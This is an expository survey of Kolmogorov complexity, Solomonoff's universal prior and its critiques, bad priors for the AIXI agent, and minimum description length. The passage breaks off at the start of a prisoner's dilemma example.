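# Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length: Reasoning about Simple and Complex Agents

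## What is Kolmogorov complexity?

Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single object, such as a text, an image or a computer program. It equals the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object on a fixed computer. An object is simple if a short program can output it, however large the object is, and complex otherwise. The measure is the central notion of algorithmic information theory, and it underlies minimum description length (MDL), a statistical method that selects the model giving the shortest total description of the data. It also gives a precise meaning to calling an agent simple or complex, since a program can specify how the agent's actions depend on its observations.

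Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently published the idea in 1964, 1965 and 1966. According to Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Kolmogorov a theory of information, and Chaitin a definition of randomness. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) jointly credits Leonid Levin, Péter Gács and Chaitin with the version in general use today, which dates from the mid-1970s.

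### Programs and the definition of K

Every digital object, including a program, is a string of bits. A universal machine is a computer that can run any other computer's programs when given an interpreter, a program that reads the other computer's code and executes it. Theorists usually use a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. Lisp or Python would also work if memory were unlimited.

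The definition requires programs to be self-delimiting, meaning that the machine can determine from the bits it has read so far that the program is over. Otherwise a program's length would provide extra information not counted in its bits, as if a third symbol, a blank, followed the zeros and ones. Bédard illustrates the problem with a toy code in which A is 10, B is 110, C is 1 and D is 0, so the stream 110 could mean B, CA or CCD. The ambiguity disappears if no codeword is the beginning of another, as with 0, 10, 110 and 111. Such a set is called prefix-free. If a machine reads its program one bit at a time, never backs up and halts on the last bit, its set of halting programs is prefix-free, because once it halts on a string it cannot go on to read a longer one that starts the same way.

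Making a string self-delimiting requires extra bits. The crudest method is to write as many ones as the string has bits, then a zero, then the string itself, which roughly doubles the length. A shorter encoding applies this method only to the string's length and then writes the string plainly. This takes about n + 2 log n + 1 bits for a string of n bits (logarithms here are always to base 2), which adds about 40 bits to a million-bit string.

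Now fix a universal machine U with self-delimiting programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

K(x) = the smallest length of any program p such that U, run on p, outputs x and halts.

Kolmogorov complexity depends only on program length, so a program that runs for a billion years counts the same as one of equal length that finishes instantly. Other measures also include running time.

A program that prints a million zeros needs the number 1,000,000, which has 20 binary digits, and an instruction to print a zero that many times. Doubling the length of the string adds one digit to the number. John Tromp designed a tiny programming language to make such sizes concrete, and his *Binary Lambda Calculus* includes a 55-bit program that prints exactly 65,536 ones. A million coin flips almost never contain a pattern to exploit, so the best program is essentially an instruction to print what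 follows, and then the million bits.

However, a string can look random and still have low complexity. Bédard imagines Alice sending Bob the first ten billion digits of pi. The digits look random, and a code based on how often each digit or block of digits occurs needs more than 3.3 bits per digit, or over 33 billion bits in all. Alice can instead send a formula for pi and the number of digits wanted, and Bob's computer can calculate them. In general, the first n bits of pi have complexity of at most about log n, which is the number of bits needed to state n.

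A string's Kolmogorov complexity is never much more than its length, since a program can always state the length and then copy the string out. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin calculated that on a particular Lisp-based machine, K(x) is at most the length of x, plus the complexity of that length, plus 441 bits.

### Describing one object with the help of another

The conditional complexity K(x given y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine receives y as an extra input. Suppose x records a million coin tosses as bits, and y is the same string with every bit flipped. Each string has a complexity of about a million bits, but K(x given y) is only a few bits, because the program just has to flip every bit of y. Extra input never increases the complexity by more than a constant, because a program can ignore it.

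Mutual algorithmic information is the number of bits saved in describing one object given the other. With K(x, y) for the length of the shortest program that outputs both strings, it is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y).

Suppose two strings of a million random bits each have the same first half and independent second halves. Describing them separately takes about two million bits, and describing them together takes about 1.5 million, so their mutual information is about 500,000 bits. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) uses mutual information to define when a controller contains a model of its surroundings, which is when the surroundings have a shorter description given the controller than without it.

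The saving is the same in both directions up to a constant. This follows from the chain rule, K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y given x\*) up to a constant, where x\* is the shortest program for x. One half of the rule is easy to prove, because x\* can be followed by a program that computes y from x\*, and no marker is needed between them since both are self-delimiting. Tromp wrote out the code that joins them, which takes 657 bits. The other half has a difficult proof, due to Gács. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, find it remarkable that the rule holds for individual objects, since the matching rule for probabilities relies on averaging. With x itself in place of x\*, the rule holds only up to a logarithmic term.

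### How much the choice of machine matters

Everything so far depends on U. The invariance theorem limits that dependence: for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

To prove this, let q be the shortest program for x on V, and let r be an interpreter that makes U behave like V. Then r followed by q is a program for x on U, and its length is the length of r plus K_V(x). So K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most the length of r, which does not depend on x. Swapping the machines gives the opposite inequality, with a second interpreter s. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter.

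The argument needs an interpreter that accepts the other machine's program unchanged. Bédard mentions a machine that can run every program, but only when the program is written as a number in tally marks, so a 20-bit program becomes about a million marks long. Such machines do not count as universal for this purpose.

The lengths of known interpreters give a sense of how big c is. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) gives a 210-bit interpreter for binary lambda calculus, written in the language itself. Roger Penrose's universal Turing machine takes 5,495 bits to encode. In the byte-based version of Tromp's language, an interpreter for Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language of eight instructions, takes 829 bits. An object's shortest description in that version is therefore at most 829 bits longer than its shortest description in Brainfuck. Levin wanted a measure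 whose constants relative to other natural measures would be at most a few hundred bits.

A constant of this kind doesn't matter in the limit. The first n bits of pi have a complexity of about log n, while n coin flips have a complexity of about n, and the gap between them outgrows any constant as n increases. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, states that invariance guarantees that, for any two machines fixed in advance, a sequence's complexity per symbol on one converges to its complexity per symbol on the other as the sequence grows.

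The guarantee is empty for a single given string, because the machine can be chosen after the string. For any x, even a million coin flips, we can build a machine V that works as follows. If the first bit of the program is 0, V prints x and halts. If it is 1, V runs the rest of the program on U. This V is universal, and every string needs at most one bit more on it than on U, but K_V(x) is 1. The theorem still holds because an interpreter for V on U has to contain x, so c is about a million for the coin flips. Sterkenburg writes that the difference for a particular sequence "can be literally anything", and *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) makes the same complaint about using K in practice. Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory "inherently asymptotic" and regard a bare statement that K(a) = b as not very meaningful.

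The choice of machine can therefore affect how short programs rank. If x is simpler than y on U, it is guaranteed to remain simpler on V only when the difference in their complexities on U exceeds the combined length of the interpreters r and s. If each interpreter is 800 bits long, two objects with complexities of 300 and 400 bits on U may well rank in the opposite order on V.

Tromp's figures suggest that description lengths in sensible languages differ by at most hundreds or thousands of bits. That difference is small for an object the size of a photograph, but it can exceed the whole length of a 300-bit rule. The theory itself also gives no grounds for dismissing V as a cheat. Anyone who wants to select among hypotheses on finite data must therefore first choose a machine, or at least a computable code. *Pushout Attachments and Conditional Complexity of Executable Models* (2026) makes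 this point about choosing between executable models.

### Most strings are incompressible

A string is incompressible if it has no description appreciably shorter than itself. Nearly all strings are incompressible, and we can prove this with a counting argument alone.

There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. The number of programs that are at least 10 bits shorter is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1.

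Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ of the 2ⁿ strings of length n, or fewer than 1 in 512, have a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself. For n = 20, there are 1,048,576 strings and only 2,047 candidate programs of 10 bits or fewer. Even fewer strings can be shortened this much, because many candidates never halt, output a string of another length, or duplicate another program's output, and the self-delimiting condition excludes more. Fewer than 1 in 524,288 strings can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

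This argument doesn't depend on the machine, so it holds for any programming language or file compressor. It is why a compressor that shortens some files must lengthen others. It also completes the coin-flip example. A fair coin makes every string of a million bits equally likely, so the chance that the result has a program 20 bits shorter than itself is less than one in half a million.

Incompressible strings have the highest Kolmogorov complexity for their length, but most of them are noise. Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information an object contains, so a page of random letters has a higher complexity than a page of an encyclopedia.

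### Why no program computes K

We cannot compute K(x) by running every program in order of length until one prints x, because some programs run forever and no general method can tell a program that will never halt from one that is just slow. This is Turing's halting problem. The following argument by contradiction shows that no other method works either.

No program can compute K. Suppose one did. It could then serve as a subroutine in a program that goes through all strings, shortest first, and prints the first one whose complexity is above n. Such a string exists for every n, since only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer. The search program consists of the subroutine, a few lines of fixed code, and the number n, which takes about 2 log n + 1 bits in self-delimiting form. If the subroutine and fixed code together take 10,000 bits and n is 20,000, then writing n takes 29 bits and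 the whole program has 10,029. But it prints a string that, by construction, no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If the subroutine is longer, a larger n gives the same contradiction, because n grows faster than log n.

Bédard presents the proof as a formal version of Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" describes that number in nineteen syllables.

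Chaitin extended the argument by replacing the subroutine with a search through all the proofs in a formal system of mathematics, looking for a proof that some particular string has complexity above n. If n is well above the complexity of the system, such a proof would again let a short program print a string that has no short program. A sound system therefore cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above a certain threshold. Bédard illustrates this by supposing that the standard axioms of set theory have a complexity of 5,000 bits. The overwhelming majority of 6,000-bit strings are then more complex than that, but the axioms are not enough to prove it for any particular one.

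The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x). *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes a procedure, taken from the standard textbook by Li and Vitányi, that approaches K(x) from above. It runs all programs in parallel and records the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length never increases and eventually reaches K(x), but nobody can tell when it has. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate this with a quote from Barron and Cover, "You know, but you do not know you know", and add that the procedure is excessively slow.

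In practice people estimate K(x) with file compressors such as gzip. A compressed file together with the decompressor is a program for the original, so K(x) is at most the size of the compressed file plus a fixed amount for the decompressor. This bound can be loose, even when the pattern is obvious. Tromp's string of 65,536 ones takes 344 bits with gzip and 352 with bzip2, compared with 55 bits for the short program. Grünwald and Vitányi think, however, that many compressors come close to K on most of the strings people care about. A small compressed file shows that an object is simple, but a large one doesn't show that it is complex, because the compressor may have missed the pattern.

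### Code lengths and probabilities

Prefix-free codes have a second use, which connects description length to probability. If the codewords of a prefix-free code have lengths L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, then

2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + 2^(−L₃) + … ≤ 1.

This is the Kraft inequality. It holds because each codeword corresponds to an interval, the set of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that codeword. A codeword of length L gets an interval of width 2^(−L). Two intervals overlap only if one codeword is a prefix of the other, which a prefix-free code rules out, so the widths add up to at most 1. Conversely, any lengths that satisfy the inequality are the codeword lengths of some prefix-free code. To construct one, we place intervals of the corresponding widths side by side, starting at 0 with the widest first. The codeword for an interval of width 2^(−L) is the first L binary digits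 of its left end.

The inequality treats short codewords as a scarce resource, much as probability is scarce: the total is 1, and what one outcome gets the others lose. The resemblance is exact enough to translate one into the other. Given a probability P(x) for each outcome, the lengths −log P(x), rounded up to whole bits, satisfy the Kraft inequality, so a code with those lengths exists. Given a code with lengths L(x), the numbers 2^(−L(x)) behave as probabilities that sum to at most 1. In short,

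length = −log probability.

Bédard's example is a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. The matching codewords have lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, 6, 6, 6. Reporting a winner takes 2 bits on average, the minimum for any prefix-free code, compared with 3 bits if every codeword has the same length. The average of −log P(x) is the entropy of the source, the central quantity in Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory. No prefix-free code can have an average length below the entropy. Rounding codeword lengths up to whole bits adds less than one bit to the average, but a code fitted to the wrong probabilities can be much longer on average.

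Entropy is a property of a source, while K is a property of a single string, and the two can differ widely. A source that sends one of two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even if each message is a million incompressible bits long. On average, though, they nearly agree. Grünwald and Vitányi state that if a computer can calculate the probabilities P, the average of K(x) under P is at least the entropy and exceeds it by at most K(P) plus a constant, where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that calculates P. For a million flips of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy is about 469,000 bits, and K(P) is tiny by comparison because the bias and the number of flips are enough to specify P. The shortest programs thus form a single code whose average length is close to the best possible for every computable source, even when the source is unknown. The same translation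 gives each string a weight of 2^(−K(x)), which is, up to a constant factor, its weight under Solomonoff's universal prior.

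## Why does a universal prior favour short programs?

A prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any data come in. Two people who see the same data but start from different priors can make different predictions, and statisticians have no agreed way to choose between priors. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed taking the prior from a universal machine. The probability of a sequence then depends on the lengths of the programs that make the machine print it, and shorter programs contribute more. Theorists have since proved many results about how well this prior predicts, but they disagree about whether those results give any reason to prefer simple hypotheses.

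### Random bits as programs

Suppose a universal machine U runs self-delimiting programs, and a fair coin toss supplies each bit it reads. The chance that the tosses produce a particular program of L bits is 2^(−L). A particular 10-bit program therefore comes up once in 1,024 runs on average, and a particular 20-bit program once in 1,048,576 runs, so the shorter program gets 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. This is because 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible results of 20 tosses begin with the 10-bit program, which halts before the machine reads the other ten tosses, while only one result matches the 20-bit program.

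The universal prior gives each string x the probability that the machine prints x and halts:

m(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that output x.

By the Kraft inequality, these probabilities add up to at most 1. They add up to less than 1 because some sequences of tosses make the machine run forever. A string can have a high probability because it has a short program or because it has many programs.

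Levin's coding theorem states that these two routes to a high probability come to the same thing:

K(x) = −log m(x), up to a constant that does not depend on x.

Half of the theorem is immediate, because the shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) by itself, so m(x) is at least that large. The other half, that a string with many long programs also has a short one, is more surprising. For example, if a string has about a billion programs (2³⁰) of 50 bits each, together they contribute 2^(−20) to its probability, and the theorem then guarantees a single program of about 20 bits, plus the constant.

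Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, proves this by constructing a code. Because m(x) is not computable, the interval construction behind the Kraft inequality cannot be applied directly. However, m(x) can be approximated from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight to the total for its output when it halts. Whenever the running total for x passes another power of two, the procedure reserves a new interval for x, half as wide as that power. The intervals for x have a combined width of at most m(x), so the intervals for all strings fit between 0 and 1. The widest interval for x yields a codeword at most 4 bits longer than −log m(x). The decoder is a fixed program, so its length is included in the constant.

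Predicting a growing sequence requires a slightly different machine, which writes its output one bit at a time, never erases anything and need not halt. Let M(x) be the probability that this machine's output begins with x when its input is random. After seeing x, Solomonoff's predictor assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1. For this machine, probability and program length match a little less closely. Schmidhuber reports in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that Gács disproved Levin's conjecture that they match up to a constant, although the gap grows at most logarithmically.

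After n zeros, a universal prior assigns a probability of roughly 1/n to a one, ignoring logarithmic factors, for most values of n. This is because a program that outputs n zeros and then a one has to specify n, which usually takes about log n bits. Levin proved a lower bound of this kind in his 1971 thesis, translated as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010). Some values of n, such as 2 to the power of a million, are much easier to specify than others of similar size, so a one after exactly that many zeros has a much higher probability.

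### The regret bound

The main argument for the universal prior concerns mixtures of predictors. Take a list of predictors, where predictor i gives a sequence x the probability μᵢ(x), and assign each a positive weight wᵢ so that the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture gives x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

A predictor's total log loss on x is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole sequence, because the probabilities of the successive symbols multiply and their logarithms add. None of the terms in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x). The mixture's regret against predictor i is therefore

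log(μᵢ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ −log wᵢ.

A mixture that gives a predictor a weight of 1/1,024 loses at most 10 bits more than that predictor in total, however long the sequence. Over a million symbols, that is at most 0.00001 bits per symbol on average. The bound holds for every sequence, even one that an opponent picks to make the mixture predict badly.

Solomonoff's prior is a mixture of this kind. The first bits that the universal machine reads select another machine to imitate, and that machine runs on the remaining bits. If the code that selects a machine is L bits long, that machine gets a weight of 2^(−L), and the regret against it is at most L bits.

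For a sequence that follows a fixed rule, the bound also limits the number of mistakes. Suppose a 300-bit code selects a machine that prints the sequence. That machine gives each actual bit a probability of 1 and has no loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most 300 bits. The mixture makes a mistake when it gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less. Each mistake adds at least one bit of loss, so there can be at most 300 mistakes, even if the sequence never ends. The bound doesn't limit when they happen, and the last one could come after a billion correct predictions.

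Convergence for random sources follows in a similar way. A source is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each next bit from the bits so far, as with a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. On average, no predictor has a lower log loss than one that uses the source's own probabilities. The mixture's expected extra loss at each step is therefore never negative, and the total over all steps is at most −log w, where w is the weight of the true source. Because these non-negative losses have a finite sum, they must shrink towards zero. Sterkenburg gives a stronger version, in which the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

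Convergence assumes that the source is computable, which may not be true of the world. The regret bound doesn't need this assumption, because it only compares the mixture with other predictors. Even if nature follows no computable law, the mixture predicts almost as well as any computable predictor. Sterkenburg compares this to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, that induction will succeed if any method can.

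### Putnam's diagonal argument

However, no computer can run a mixture of all computable predictors. Hilary Putnam published the underlying argument in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

For any computable predictor p, we can construct a sequence that p predicts badly. At each step, we run p on the bits so far and append whichever bit p assigns the lower probability, or either bit if they are tied. The sequence is computable because p is. Since p assigns each bit in the sequence a probability of at most one half, its total log loss is at least n bits after n symbols. A program that generates the sequence in the same way predicts it perfectly, so p's regret relative to that program grows without limit.

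Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that if p always gives both bits a probability of one half, the construction can produce a string of zeros. Laplace's rule is a slightly better predictor. It estimates the probability of a one as (number of ones so far + 1)/(number of bits so far + 2). If we start with a zero and break ties with a zero, the construction gives 010101 and so on. Laplace's rule never detects the alternation, because it counts the bits but ignores their order. We could add a predictor for alternating sequences to the mixture, but the new mixture would also be computable, so the construction would produce a sequence that it predicts badly. A refinement of the argument shows that a computable predictor must itself be complex to predict well on all sequences up to a high level of complexity.

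Solomonoff and Levin's approach partly avoids the problem by letting the universal machine accept programs that get stuck. No program can list exactly the computable predictors, because no general method can tell which programs will keep producing predictions forever. A program can list the larger class that includes those that get stuck, and a computer can approximate the resulting mixture M(x) from below. Levin proved that this larger class has a universal member, which the computable measures lack. A universal member gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it.

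The difficulty returns with predictions, because a prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of both quantities rise over time, so their ratio can go up or down, and we can't tell how close it is to its final value. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate the predictions from below either. If one could, we could write ones until its lower bound on the probability of another one exceeded one half, then write a zero and start again. The bound must eventually exceed one half, because a sequence that continued with ones forever would be computable. The sequence we build this way is also computable, but the predictor gives the wrong bit a probability above one half infinitely often, which contradicts the proof that it converges on every computable sequence.

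Anyone who uses the prior in practice has to stop the approximation at some point and make a prediction. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence that it fails to predict.

### Does simplicity do any of the work?

The proof of the regret bound relies only on dominance, the property that the mixture gives every sequence at least wᵢ times the probability that predictor i gives it. Sterkenburg argues that dominance accounts for the proved merits of Solomonoff's prior and that simplicity adds nothing to the explanation. Any positive weights that sum to at most 1 would give the mixture this property. We could give half of the total weight to one program of ten million bits, and the mixture would still converge on every computable source.

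Sterkenburg supports this with a theorem that three ways of constructing universal priors all produce the same class of priors. One can feed fair coin tosses to a universal machine, feed it random bits from one of many other computable sources, or mix predictors using any computable set of positive weights. Suppose the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten. A program of 20 ones then has a probability of about 0.12, while a program of 10 zeros has a probability of one in ten billion. The resulting prior is still universal, even though program length no longer determines weight.

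The correspondence between codes and probabilities further weakens the case for simplicity. Every prior corresponds to a code that gives shorter codewords to more likely outcomes, so every prior favours simplicity under some code. A preference for short descriptions therefore rules nothing out until someone chooses the code. Sterkenburg raises the same objection to claims that the simplicity bias of neural networks approximates Solomonoff's prior.

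This argument is right about convergence, but the weights still matter when data are limited. The mixture's regret relative to a predictor with a weight of 2^(−20) can reach 20 bits. For a predictor with a weight of 2^(−10,000,000), it can reach ten million bits, which may be more than all the data anyone will ever collect on the question. Not every predictor can have a large weight, because the weights sum to at most 1. For example, at most 1,024 predictors can have a weight of 1/1,024 or higher.

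Some preference for simplicity is in fact unavoidable. The universal prior m dominates every computable set of weights, and Gács gives the size of the constant. Together with the coding theorem, his result implies that for any computable weighting w and any hypothesis h,

−log w(h) ≥ K(h) − K(w), up to a constant.

A weighting with a short description therefore cannot give a high weight to a complex hypothesis. The weighting that gives half its weight to a ten-million-bit program does so only because its definition includes the program. If the program is incompressible, specifying the weighting takes about ten million bits. The inequality sets no lower limit on the weight of a simple hypothesis. It also uses a measure of complexity defined relative to a particular machine, so we can't use it to choose the machine.

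### Different machines, different predictions

Suppose the first ten bits of a sequence are zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever, so a prior based on Python favours another zero. Neth describes a "gruesome" machine on which the second program is shorter, and a prior based on that machine can favour a one. The name comes from Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue, but if the next one is grue, it will be blue. Green seems simpler to us, but someone whose language had "grue" as a basic word would need a longer definition for "green".

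Defenders of Solomonoff's approach reply that the difference eventually disappears. Because each machine can interpret the other's programs, each prior is part of the other's mixture, and the regret between them is at most about the length of the interpreter. That bound is small relative to a billion symbols, but it doesn't rule out a large disagreement about the eleventh bit of a sequence. Neth grants that any two universal priors, once normalised so that their probabilities add up to 1, converge to the same predictions with probability 1 according to the priors themselves. Sterkenburg notes that for any two such predictors there are also sequences on which their predictions never converge.

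Neth's main objection is that this reply conflicts with the usual answer to the problem of computability, which is to use a computable approximation of the uncomputable prior. By Putnam's argument, every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case the convergence theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that in such cases at least one of the two priors gives a positive probability to polarisation, in which shared evidence moves their predictions towards maximal disagreement.

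Two people with different priors can keep disagreeing even after seeing the same data. Suppose one person's prior puts all its weight on fair coin tosses, while another's splits its weight equally between fair coin tosses and an endless string of zeros. After a thousand zeros, the first person still gives the next zero a probability of one half, while the second is almost certain of it, and more zeros will not bring their predictions closer.

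Neth considers the response that an approximation is only a calculating tool, while the agent's real prior is the uncomputable one. But a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior. We could also require all approximations to rule out the same sequences. They would then converge, but only by assuming in advance that certain computable patterns never occur, and the universal prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

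The dilemma defeats the claim to universality, but it is less of a problem for using mixtures in practice. A mixture of a thousand computable predictors is itself computable, and its regret bound holds against each of them. If two such mixtures both include the true source, both converge to it and so come to agree. They can keep disagreeing in the way Neth describes only if the data come from a source that at least one of them leaves out. The choice of predictors is therefore an assumption about the world, and it doesn't follow from a preference for short programs.

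### Universal priors that ruin an agent

A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but an agent's actions affect what it observes, so a bad choice of machine can do the agent permanent harm. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI has a universal prior over computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

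Their main example is the "dogmatic prior", which makes AIXI follow almost any chosen computable policy. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and consider an environment that behaves exactly like the original universal mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. It is still universal, because every computable environment keeps some positive weight.

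As long as the agent follows the policy, the punishing environment and the original mixture predict the same observations, so no amount of experience changes their relative weights. The agent's expected reward from deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so it never deviates while it expects the policy to earn more than ε. Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3. An AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior sticks to this policy, although guessing at random would earn 1/2.

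Another construction, the "indifference prior", makes all actions look equally good to an agent with a lifetime of m steps. The machine uses the first m bits of its program to decide which of the agent's actions to flip before passing the actions to the environment. Since those bits are random, the agent's choices have no effect on what it expects to happen.

These results also undermine a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which scores an agent by its average reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as we like if we choose the right universal prior.

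The dogmatic machine can do well even on a test meant to exclude such machines, which accepts a machine only if it and some standard machine have short interpreters for each other. It needs −log ε extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, which is only 10 bits when ε is 1/1,024. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mainly on the complexity of the standard machine and of the policy, and a policy of doing nothing is very simple. Leike and Hutter also object that the test only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to avoid this choice by giving machines probabilities according to how easily they simulate each other, which fails because no stable set of such probabilities exists.

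The underlying problem is that AIXI doesn't explore enough to discover that its prior is wrong. Adding exploration helps, but the agent must then try actions it believes are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. An agent that cares only about its next reward does learn to predict sequences well, because threats about the distant future cannot influence it.

### Program length relative to available information

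Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland replied in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (September 2026). They accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning, but they measure program length relative to all the information that a person or computer already has, rather than looking for the right machine.

An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range, and we have seen that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit these observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values at 0. Most people would guess that the function returns its input, which gives 0. But the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, also fits and gives 9. Past experience cannot tell us which guess is right, because predicting which functions will come up next is the same kind of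 problem. However, anyone could have proposed the first function before seeing the data, while singling out the second in advance would have required knowing the three observations.

To make this precise, Ebtekar and colleagues give the universal machine a second input q, which contains everything already available, such as the files on a computer or a snapshot of the web. A program can then refer to something in q instead of spelling it out. For a reader who has memorised *Hamlet*, for instance, "Text of Hamlet" is a complete description of the play. Let M^q(x) be the probability that the machine's output begins with x when it runs a random program with access to q.

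Now compare M^q with a rival predictor whose code is p, and let M^(p,q) be the prior of a machine that has access to both p and q. Such a machine can run p at a small fixed cost, so M^(p,q)(x) is at least a constant fraction of the probability that the rival gives x. It follows that

regret of M^q against the rival ≤ log(M^(p,q)(x)/M^q(x)), up to a constant.

The right-hand side is a form of mutual algorithmic information. It measures the information about the data that the rival's code contains and q lacks. A rival can beat M^q by at most this amount plus the constant.

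The older bound, based on program length, can be far weaker than the new one. If a rival's code includes a million random bits that have nothing to do with the data, the older bound allows it to win by a million bits, while the new one allows it almost no advantage. A rival whose code includes 5,000 unpredictable bits of the data could win by about 5,000 bits, but only because those bits were in its code beforehand.

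A second theorem limits how much such information a program can add to the rival's code. Suppose an r-bit program writes that code, with access to q and unlimited random bits. On average, the code then contains at most r bits of extra information about the data, plus a constant. A designer who starts from q and adds 200 bits of new code can therefore expect to gain at most about 200 bits over M^q.

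Ebtekar and colleagues point out that when q is finite, consulting it amounts to running ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different machine, one with q built in. This settles part of the dispute over which machine to use, because the choice now depends on what information is available, which is a matter of fact for a given person or computer. Someone with several programming languages can include interpreters for all of them in q, and using any one then takes only the few bits needed to point to it.

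The constants depend on the reference machine that reads q, so someone still has to choose that machine. One suggestion is to agree on a minimal machine for which the constants are small. On one of Neth's gruesome machines the theorem would still be true, but the constants could be too large for it to mean much. Someone also has to decide what belongs in q. An engineer who gives an AI system access to more files changes the prior used in the theorem to judge the system's predictions.

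Sterkenburg's point about dominance still holds. The new proof depends on M^q dominating its rivals, and any other universal prior with access to q would satisfy the same theorem with a different constant. The result therefore shows that, apart from the constant, nobody can expect to do much better than M^q with the information they have. It doesn't show that the world is simple or that short programs are likely to be true. M^q may still predict badly, but then any rival that someone could have written from the same information with little new code would probably do badly too.

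M^q is also uncomputable, so nobody can use it directly. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that runs all programs in parallel and gives a 2^(−n) share of the computing time to those that start with a given n-bit string. It competes well with every predictor that is both short and fast, but it takes longer than each one by a factor that grows exponentially with that predictor's length.

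Finally, the theorem applies only to log loss, which lets an uncertain predictor limit its losses by keeping its probabilities near one half. If we count wrong guesses instead, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which M^q guesses every bit wrong. On the same sequence, either a program that always guesses 0 or one that always guesses 1 is right at least half the time, though neither contains any real information about the data. This limits what we can conclude from the theorem about agents, which usually have to commit to a single action.

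## How does minimum description length choose between models of an agent?

Minimum description length selects the candidate model that gives the shortest total description of what the agent did. It uses codes whose lengths a computer can calculate, because no program can compute K or the universal prior. Jorma Rissanen introduced the method in 1978, partly inspired by Kolmogorov's 1965 paper.

Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that MDL replaces the universal machine with a description method limited enough that we can always find the shortest description of the data. But some regular data, such as moves that follow the binary digits of pi, will then look random.

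### Two-part codes

The oldest version of MDL selects the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D given H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D given H) is the number needed to state the data D with its help. If H assigns probabilities to data, the second term is −log P(D given H), by the correspondence between codes and probabilities.

Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to points on a graph. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point and leaves no errors to describe, but its coefficients take many bits. A straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large errors. The total number of bits needed to describe the curve and its errors is usually smallest for a polynomial of intermediate degree.

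As with the machine that defines K, we have to choose the code for hypotheses before seeing the data. We also have to use the same code whatever the length of the record. Grünwald shows that if the code changes with the length, MDL may select a model that just stores the record, however long the record becomes. With a fixed code, MDL eventually finds the true source for many kinds of model lists, provided the source is on the list. This guarantee doesn't put an upper limit on how much data MDL needs, so the choice of code still matters for a record of a few hundred moves.

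### A record of 200 moves

In each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose an agent copies its opponent's previous move in all but four of 200 rounds. We want to describe the agent's moves to a receiver who knows the opponent's moves.

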